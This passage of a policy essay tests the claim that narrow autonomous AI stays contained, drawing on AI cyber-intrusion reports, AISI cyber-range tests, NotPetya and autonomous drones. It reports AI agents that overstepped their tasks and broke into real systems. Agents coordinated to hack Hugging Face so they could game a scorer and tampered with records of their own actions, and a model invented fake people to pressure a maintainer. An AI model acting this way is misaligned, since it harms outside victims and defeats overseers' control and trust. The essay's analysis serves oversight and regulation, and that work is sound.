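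One French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's handful out of 30, although a small party's website is presumably easier to enter than a government agency. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations.

A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Anthropic does not say whether the system could track targets. But the theft shows that an enemy doesn't need to capture a drone to get the kind of software that guides it. A report Microsoft published in July on one of the group's methods supports part of this account.

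The most automated operations ran for hours or days with little supervision. In one, criminals broke into a software provider and used its systems to steal about 200 customers' data. They also collected access tokens from more than 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attack spread far beyond the provider, but the criminals had broken in to reach its customers.

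According to Anthropic, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them and were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. Some narrower tasks ran without human involvement. For example, a fleet of agents collected publicly accessible material on a schedule.

Anthropic also warns that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but in several of the most serious intrusions a person directed every step. For the argument from experience, this means that low autonomy doesn't imply little harm, and that a serious intrusion isn't automatically evidence against autonomous systems.

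Governments have since reported attacks on their own systems. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes a breach that Canada's foreign ministry discovered on November 25, 2026, in a system for issuing export permits. Britain's welfare and pensions department and the European Commission had also suffered attacks that officials linked to AI. These disclosures are independent of Anthropic, but they include little about how much the AI did by itself. Canada did not identify the attackers or say whether they had taken anything.

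### Capability in controlled tests

Tests by the United Kingdom government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide more independent evidence. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, December 2025).

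AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives an estimate of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after it detected GTG-1002. The operators in that campaign left Claude to work for hours at a time, but those hours may have included many short tasks, failed attempts and results that needed checking.

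In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

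AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack, rather than single tasks, by building simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. These networks were easy targets, with weak security and no defenders, and the models started with access to them.

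AISI's "Zero Energy" range has much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the range's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Nobody approved individual steps, so the models ran without the checks that GTG-1002's operators had provided a year earlier.

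The test still differed from a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In September, Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), had found no successful attacks by that model against fully hardened targets. The results may differ because the two evaluations used different targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the AISI result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

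AISI considers the result a minimum, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools or larger budgets could improve it. Much of the record of real intrusions now involves weaker models. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Mythos or the company's other most capable models. Limited harm from older models only weakly supports premise 4, that more capable systems will stay contained too.

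These abilities are also hard to confine to a few companies. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the finding can't be used to predict how quickly open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

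### NotPetya and the 2025 campaign

Autonomous software had already caused much wider damage in June 2017. NotPetya was malware that copied itself between computers and made the data on them unusable. It spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. In a statement reproduced by The Cipher Brief, the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and part of Russia's effort to destabilize Ukraine.

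The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Six of the largest corporate victims, including the drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of that estimate must come from other victims. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET put 80 percent of the damage in Ukraine. That would leave $2 billion for the rest of the world, slightly less than the six companies' losses alone. The two figures are rough or count different things, but both imply at least roughly $2 billion in damage outside Ukraine.

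NotPetya had only one of Aguirre's three properties, autonomy once released. It followed fixed instructions, could do only a few things and had no intelligence in his sense. It did not stay contained because it worked exactly as designed, and it was designed to spread and destroy. Its makers had no practical way to call back all the copies. Premise 2, that the failures of narrow autonomous systems have stayed contained, was therefore false for software in 2017, eight years before the GTG-1002 campaign.

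NotPetya's narrowness did nothing to limit the damage, which counts against premise 3. A defender of the safe harbor could reply that NotPetya was a weapon rather than a failed product, and that no auditor would have approved a safety case for it. That is a good defense of Aguirre's rule, which requires such a case, but it doesn't answer the objection to premise 3.

GTG-1002 used a far more general and intelligent system, yet no published evidence suggests that its attacks spread beyond the organizations its operators had chosen. (Whether a general model doing one job should count as narrow is a separate question.) People specified each target and approved the main escalations, and the agents did not copy themselves onto every computer they could reach. The attackers' aims also differed, since spies usually want to avoid attention and have little reason to disrupt unrelated organizations.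 This comparison can't show which of these differences explains the apparent containment, but it does rule out greater narrowness as the explanation.

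## General models given one task: do they count as narrow?

The fuel-tank classifier in a self-targeting drone can only label objects in pictures. Claude, the model the GTG-1002 hackers used, can help break into a network, but it can also translate a poem or plan a holiday, and it keeps those abilities whatever job it is doing. If each system did only its one job for a year, their activity logs would look equally narrow.

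The classifier is *narrow by construction*, meaning it can do nothing outside its task. Claude had many other abilities but was *narrow by assignment*, because people had given it one kind of work. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, since a classifier that fails mislabels pictures, while a general model that departs from its assignment may do anything else its abilities and tools allow.

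Aguirre defines narrow AI by how it is built. Developers train it for a particular task or a small set of tasks and must retrain it before it can do others. A general model can often switch tasks with only a new sentence in its instructions. By his definition, Claude was not narrow when GTG-1002 used it, and it would not become narrow if a bank used it only to answer questions about mortgages.

### A chess engine, a coding assistant and a cyber model

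A chess engine takes in a position and returns a legal move, and no position will make it send an email. The training method may be more general than the engine, since developers can often use it to produce a program that plays Go, but that takes new training and results in a different program. By contrast, a language model that plays chess on a computer it controls could edit the file that stores the position if it is losing.

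A general language model restricted to coding is narrow only in the task it is assigned, and that task is broad. A company might instruct the model to help with programming and block other requests, but a program can do almost anything a computer can do. GTG-1002, for example, used a programming tool for spying.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case from ordinary office work, in which an engineer told a coding assistant to examine proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get an access token from a file that also held production passwords. In 10 sessions over three weeks, it sent the whole file to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and exposed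 more passwords.

The account comes from NordLayer, whose monitoring product found the leak, and people had sent the assistant to the file. But the assistant was doing programming work the whole time, so a rule restricting it to coding would not have prevented the leak.

A general model trained further for cyber work normally keeps most of its other skills. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* calls Claude Mythos 5 Anthropic's "cybersecurity-focused" model, but Anthropic also tested it on identifying where a photograph was taken and on gathering data for a statistics task.

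OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer example. Copies of it took part in a large cyberattack in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) then used the same model to read and summarize more than a thousand long transcripts of the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) The model could do both jobs without retraining, although its analysis was unreliable and contained errors that a reasonable person given enough time would mostly have avoided.

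### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July attack began as a test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require breaking into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other route. According to the benchmark's creators, the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets, so some agents had impossible tasks.

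Many of those agents instead looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised on an internal service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories.

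The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers and were trying to get around that check, but OpenAI had not included one.

In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, so misunderstanding the assignment doesn't explain it. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined anyway because they expected the results to help the group and because they tended to help other agents. The assigned task therefore did little to limit what agents did, even when they could describe it correctly.

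One agent found a way in and the others followed, so the figure of 700 does not represent hundreds of independent decisions to attack a company. It is much better evidence of how quickly a failure can spread among agents that communicate than of how often an isolated agent would do the same. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents reached the message board. Among the 533 that had already been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined it. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyze most of the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

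### Wrong about what was real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

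Nobody had told these models where they could and couldn't look. The only real boundary was supposed to be the lack of an internet connection. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend.

That is a reasonable description of how the break-ins started, but a less convincing one of how some continued. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four separate runs. In each run, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. A third model, which Anthropic was using for internal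 research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, so Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

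The UK's AISI deliberately left the internet connection on in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a simulated intrusion in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so even the 21 percent is a rough guide.

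In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

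Follow-up studies by AISI and Anthropic came out on October 23. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated, but correcting that mistake did not reliably stop it.

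The large difference between models suggests that general models don't inevitably depart from their assignments. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training. The other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested, in which case their good behavior is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

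### Tasks that had nothing to do with hacking

A model told to attack a simulated network might be expected to attack a real one by mistake, but it is more surprising when a model does so while filling in a spreadsheet. OpenAI traced the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack to training runs in May. On May 8, an agent needed files it couldn't reach without the internet to complete a spreadsheet, so it tried to break into an internal service to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a file from a protein database left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it.

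Engadget describes similar behavior by Anthropic's models on government websites. While trying to identify the location in the photograph, Mythos 5 found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. For the statistics task, it got a token from a state agency's website, which let it avoid a fee visitors were supposed to pay.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to perform example tasks on random web pages, and it had found a page with a tip form. The police system flagged the tip as spam. The model barely departed from its assignment, since filling in a form is the kind of task it had been told to perform, and the instructions were so vague that they excluded very little.

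Other governments have reported cases. OpenAI apologized to Australia in September after its agents accessed four government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. The agents wrote files to one of them, a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they reached anyone's medical records. Kumari also lists an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark among those that exposed weaknesses in testing environments.

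On October 15, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several AI developers had read business records and personal data at Indian organizations during research and testing. It said the agents' actions "exceeded the authorisation of their assigned tasks". A government official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). In one case, an agent working on an American company's data reached the systems of an Indian firm that did back-office work for the company.

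### Nobody chose these targets

GTG-1002's agents apparently kept to the targets their operators had picked. In the 2026 incidents, no attacker directed the agents. The testers wanted an answer to an exercise or a completed spreadsheet, and they would have stopped the agents if they had known what was happening.

Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* makes the same distinction about the Indian cases and warns against treating agents that exceed their scope the same as agents directed by criminals. The victim suffers unauthorized access either way, but the two raise different questions about intent and accountability. Deliberate campaigns can also be much larger. In September 2026, the security firm GreyNoise reported an AI-run campaign that had compromised print-management software at 395 organizations in 48 countries.

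The agents in the Hugging Face attack received directions from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments over the message board, about a tenth of all assignments there while it was active. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they accepted such requests. If so, the agents' training to help each other conflicted with the tasks their developer had given them, and nobody had made sure that they would put the developer's tasks first.

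### How much can faulty tests show?

The obvious objection is that these were faulty tests, not ordinary deployments. Developers had switched off safeguards that released models have, and some tasks were impossible. Anthropic's models had also received false information about where they were. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

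The agents reached real systems, even though they were being tested. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. This shows that tests can cause harm, but not that the same behavior is common when paying customers use the models. A more useful point is that an agent should keep to its assigned task even when the test is faulty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

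The missing safeguards matter a great deal for predicting how often a released product will attack somebody. But removing them is the right way to test how well an assigned task alone restrains a general model. The test was still untidy, because only OpenAI's case, of the three main ones, gave the agents an explicit limit that they then ignored. The instructions in the Anthropic and AISI tests left the limit largely unstated.

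Most runs stayed within their scope, even under these conditions. Whether that is good enough depends on the number of runs. If an agent leaves its scope with probability *q* in each run, the expected number of departures in *n* runs is *qn*. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs give a *q* of about 0.000043. At that rate, a service handling a million tasks a day would have about 43 departures daily. This is not a reliable forecast, since the tests were unusual and most of the runs may never have had a route to the internet. But it shows how an agent that rarely leaves its scope differs from a system that can't, such as a chess engine, which sends no emails however many games it plays.

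### Two readings of the cyber cases

A defender of the safe harbor can argue that none of these incidents counts against premise 2, which holds that the failures of narrow autonomous systems have stayed contained. The models were general and mostly very capable, and they ran for long periods without anyone approving their steps. They had all three of Aguirre's properties or came close, so they were not narrow autonomous systems. The incidents may even support drawing the line where all three properties meet, because that is where agents attacked targets nobody had chosen.

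This is correct for systems that are narrow by construction. The evidence for the line is weaker. Failures among systems with all three properties show that those systems are risky, but they don't show that a system with only two is much safer. Showing that would require a comparison, which these incidents can't provide because every model in them was general.

If the defender sets the incidents aside because a general model doing one job is not narrow, the same rule removes every customer service bot and coding assistant built on a general model from the "wide use" in premise 1. That leaves mostly machines such as lawn mowers and drones, along with older software.

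A company can instruct an existing general model to do only one task in an afternoon, which is much easier than building a narrow system. Regulators will therefore probably find that many of the products submitted for a narrow-AI exemption are built on general models. The incidents are directly relevant to these products because they show that such instructions can fail to restrict a model even when it interprets them correctly.

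Aguirre's requirement that developers design and train a narrow system specifically for its tasks should keep general models given one task from qualifying for the exemption. But a company could take a general model, train it further on mortgage documents, and claim in good faith that it had specifically designed and trained a mortgage assistant. The exemption would then depend on whether the auditor asked what the model could do before that training and whether it could still do those things.

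So the incidents are not counterexamples to the claim about narrow autonomy, but they are a serious warning about who might benefit from it.

### Which property each case tests

Anthropic's break-ins required little skill, since weak passwords and similar openings were enough. They are mainly evidence about autonomy, because a person approving each step would have had a good chance of noticing that the target was a real company.

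The AISI incident is a better test of generality. The agent was given the task of getting through a simulated network, and it turned to inventing people and persuading a stranger. A program that could only probe networks could not have done that, however long it ran unsupervised.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran for days without approval, found flaws that nobody had reported, and switched between hacking, organizing other agents and tampering with records of their own actions. Autonomy, intelligence and generality were all high, so the case can't show which of them mattered most. In GTG-1002, the model was general and capable but people kept the main decisions, so the case tests intelligence and generality under limited autonomy.

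None of these cases tests autonomy in a system that can do only one thing. For that, the self-targeting drones remain the closest evidence.

### What a regulator would have to check

To establish whether a product is narrow, the regulator has to examine the underlying model. A log of the product doing its one job is not enough, because a general model that follows its instructions produces the same log. If the developer started from a general model, testers should remove the product's instructions and filters and test the model on unrelated tasks. If a mortgage assistant can write working software once these are removed, it is a general model with a restriction.

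Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A system's structure is better evidence that an ability is absent. A classifier with 20 possible labels can output only those labels, and an auditor can confirm that by reading the code.

Structure can also restrict a general model from outside. Suppose a company uses one to filter email, and ordinary software accepts only "spam" or "not spam" as its answer and gives it no other connections. The model still has all its abilities, but the worst it can do is mislabel messages. It would be reasonable to treat that product as narrow for as long as the surrounding software holds. (A restricted output is not always harmless, of course. Lavender's was a number from 1 to 100.)

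A mortgage assistant that can browse the web, run programs and send email has no such restriction. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay inside its boundaries. The Hugging Face attack shows that outside restrictions can fail too. OpenAI had given its agents a connection for installing software packages, and the agents turned it into a message board and a route to the internet. An auditor should therefore treat every connection as a possible way out, including those the developer added for a harmless purpose.

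Any approval should cover a particular version with particular tools, because a company can replace the model inside a product, or connect the product to a new service, without changing its name or advertised task. The number of copies also matters. The agents in OpenAI's test did things together that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have done. If a product will run as a thousand copies that can reach one another, testing one copy is not enough.

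## What has kept the harm limited

Premise 3 of the argument from experience is that failures stayed contained because the systems were narrow. NotPetya is evidence against it, but one piece of malware could be an exception. A broader test is to list what plausibly limited the harm in these cases and ask whether an equally narrow system could escape each limit. If it could, narrowness was not what limited the harm.

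| Limit | Where it applied | Does it come from narrowness? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones with a radio link | No, the enemy does it |
| Small warheads, short range, small batteries | Front-line drones | No, they depend on the aircraft |
| Unreliable recognition | Self-targeting drones | Partly |
| People approving targets or steps | Target locks, Lavender, GTG-1002 | No, people can drop the requirement |
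| Model providers watching accounts | Cyber intrusions by AI agents | No, and narrow software can avoid it |
| Defenders | Drones and intrusions | No |
| Scarce parts | Drones | No |
| Law | All of them | No |

Narrowness rules out some kinds of harm. A drone's classifier can't invent a fake identity or steal a password, both of which agents built on general models have done. But narrowness doesn't limit how much damage a system can do through its one task.

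### How jamming pushed the operator out

Jamming is the clearest example of how an outside limit can fail. It stops many radio-controlled drones before they reach their targets, but it does nothing to a drone that flies without a control link. Hindustan Times notes that such a drone also doesn't reveal where its operator is.

Jamming limited the harm from piloted drones, but the better it worked, the more it encouraged both armies to build drones that didn't need a pilot. Removing the pilot also removed the only person who could call off an attack.

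Jamming alone did not force the armies to remove the operator, because fiber-optic cables and mesh networks both keep a pilot in control. Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, in addition to cables in 2025. It relied on them more after February 2026, when SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorized Starlink satellite terminals.

### Bigger aircraft and better recognition

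A small drone's battery and warhead limit the damage it can do, whatever its software. Those limits are not permanent features of autonomous flight, because the United States is putting autonomy software into much larger aircraft. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models of uncrewed jet into production, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, to fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade at about $30 million each. The YFQ-44A has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight, so the Air Force can load new tactics as a software update. The Air Force describes the jets as semi-autonomous, and they are not evidence that anyone has put self-targeting software on a large aircraft.

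Of the limits listed, only unreliable recognition comes partly from narrowness, because a classifier can't judge the scene around a target as a pilot can. A legal adviser at the ICRC similarly warned in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* of an "incredibly high" risk that such systems will misidentify targets.

Poor target recognition limits harm by making armies reluctant to use self-targeting drones, but it also makes the drones attack the wrong things. Better recognition would lower the error rate, but it could increase the total number of wrong attacks if armies then used more drones. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones and 10 percent attack the wrong object, for a total of 100 wrong attacks. If better software cuts the error rate to 2 percent and the army trusts it enough to send 20,000, the total rises to 400. Recognition seems to be improving, at least in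 the distance at which it works.

### Approval under pressure

People can stop approving individual targets even if the software stays just as narrow. American doctrine already allows for this. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. People now initiate actions, but the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

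This is evidence of where the Pentagon may be heading rather than of its current practice. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Human monitoring also depends on having people assigned to do it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the U.S. government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon division that teaches staff about responsible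 AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

Ukraine's written rule is stricter. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Yet a former defense minister has described a fully autonomous test in Crimea, and a drone maker has claimed a lethal one in 2024. Either the rule allows exceptions for tests or the people running them ignored it, and a country fighting for survival has strong reasons to relax such a rule. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor interviewed in the same article, thinks human approval is an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software. The testimony about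 Lavender supports him, but his claim is too broad, because the operators of GTG-1002 seem to have made real decisions.

### Companies that can refuse or switch off

Anthropic was able to ban GTG-1002's accounts because the hackers were using a model that ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Nobody can cut off a drone's classifier this way, because it runs on a cheap board inside the drone. The classifier is small enough to fit there largely because it does so little, so narrowness makes it easier to avoid a provider's control. Hackers can also avoid that control by downloading an open-weight model.

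Providers are also losing influence over some military users. In June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. The military's reason is understandable, since a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would put troops at risk. But it also means a company that discovers misuse can't stop it by cutting off access.

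A company can still refuse before it signs a contract, though refusing may hurt its business. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

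### Killing by number

Each limit so far applies to a single weapon or user. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that the main danger of autonomous weapons is their number. The size of an attack with piloted weapons depends on how many trained people can take part. A weapon that finds its own targets needs no pilot, so a few people could launch as many as they can afford. Even if each carried only enough explosive to kill one person, a large enough attack could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction. Russell helped popularize the argument in a 2017 short film made with the Future of Life Institute.

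The expected number of deaths, *D*, is

*D* = *N* × *s* × *h* × *k*,

where *N* is the number of drones that get past the defenders, *s* is the share of those that work and reach the area, *h* is the chance that a drone in the area hits a person, and *k* is the number of deaths per hit. Suppose nobody shoots any down, so that *N* is 10,000, with *s* = 0.5, *h* = 0.3 and *k* = 1. The attack kills 1,500 people. Only *N* is unusual. Half of the drones fail on the way, and most of those that arrive miss.

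The cost would be modest for an army. The Fourth Law's figures for its $150 module imply a drone costing $750 to $1,500. At $1,200 each with the module, 10,000 drones cost $12 million, less than half the target price of one of the Air Force's uncrewed jets. (The module provides a target lock, so this assumes that self-targeting software would cost about the same.)

A large attack can also use up a city's interceptors. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet, reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance succeed up to 95 percent of the time. That is a best case, and Ukraine's interceptors often chase Shaheds, which are much larger than quadcopters. But suppose a city has 1,000 interceptors, each of which has a 95 percent chance of destroying a different drone. Against 1,000 attackers, about 50 get through and, on the assumptions above, kill about 8 people. Against 10,000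 attackers, about 9,050 get through and kill about 1,360 people. The attack is 10 times as large but kills about 180 times as many people, because the defenders run out of interceptors. A city that has coped well with small attacks therefore can't assume that it would cope with a large one.

### Trucks, closed doors and pilots

The calculation leaves out the work of preparing and launching the drones. If each drone weighs 3 kg, 10,000 of them weigh 30 tonnes, and someone has to buy, store, charge and arm them, then drive them unnoticed to within a few kilometers of the target. If one person can prepare and launch a drone every five minutes, launching them all within an hour would take about 830 people. Flying them by hand would also take about 3,300 pilots, assuming each flight lasts 20 minutes. Software that replaced the pilots would cut the workforce by about 80 percent, but the operation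 would still need far more than "a few people". Automatic launchers could reduce the number further.

Once the first drones exploded, anyone who could get indoors would also do so, and a drone looking for people can't hit someone behind a closed door. If that cut *h* from 0.3 to 0.03, deaths would fall from 1,500 to 150. Nets help too. Since all the drones would probably run the same software, a disguise that fooled one might fool thousands, but a weakness in the defenses would also let thousands through. The outcome could therefore be much better or much worse than the formula's average.

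The hardest objection for Russell is that armies with thousands of drone pilots already do harm on this scale without autonomy. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. If only a tenth of them had been piloted attack drones, and only a tenth of those had hit, that would still be about 20,000 hits.

This objection shows that autonomy adds less for a large army than Russell's argument might suggest. The objection is much weaker for groups that can raise money but can't train thousands of pilots. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organizations unless states prohibit them.

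No one is known to have carried out such an attack with self-targeting drones, so the argument is a projection. It still undermines premise 4, that more capable narrow systems will stay contained, because the calculation increases only the number of drones. Each drone is no more general, intelligent or powerful than one that has killed a single person.

### A $249 computer and no export license

Small groups' access to such weapons depends largely on parts, and the important ones are cheap. Nvidia's Jetson Orin retails from $249, and target-lock modules cost less.

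Two export control agreements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, do not cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Hindustan Times explains that the Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, restricts delivery systems by how much they can carry and how far. Its strictest category covers anything that can carry 500 kg more than 300 km, while a small quadcopter carries a few kilograms for perhaps 20 km. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, added surveillance software and intrusion tools in 2013.

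Nvidia says it designs the Jetson Orin for civilian robotics and does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can find it on resale markets. The Starlink cutoff was a stronger control because SpaceX could disable terminals that Russian troops already had. That was possible because a terminal has to connect to the company's satellites, whereas a computer in a drone with no radio link can't receive a command to shut down.

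A government could add the software to a control list, but inspectors would struggle to enforce the listing because they can't tell from the hardware whether a drone chooses its own targets. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the code only after a drone crashed, and its makers could easily encrypt the code next time.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Existing law requires armies that use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The dispute is about whether to add bans and limits specific to these weapons.

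The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Their latest review conference ended early on November 21, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Anews reports that government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

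The wording was a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak, conference president Julien Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Campaigners had wanted much more, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organizations called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

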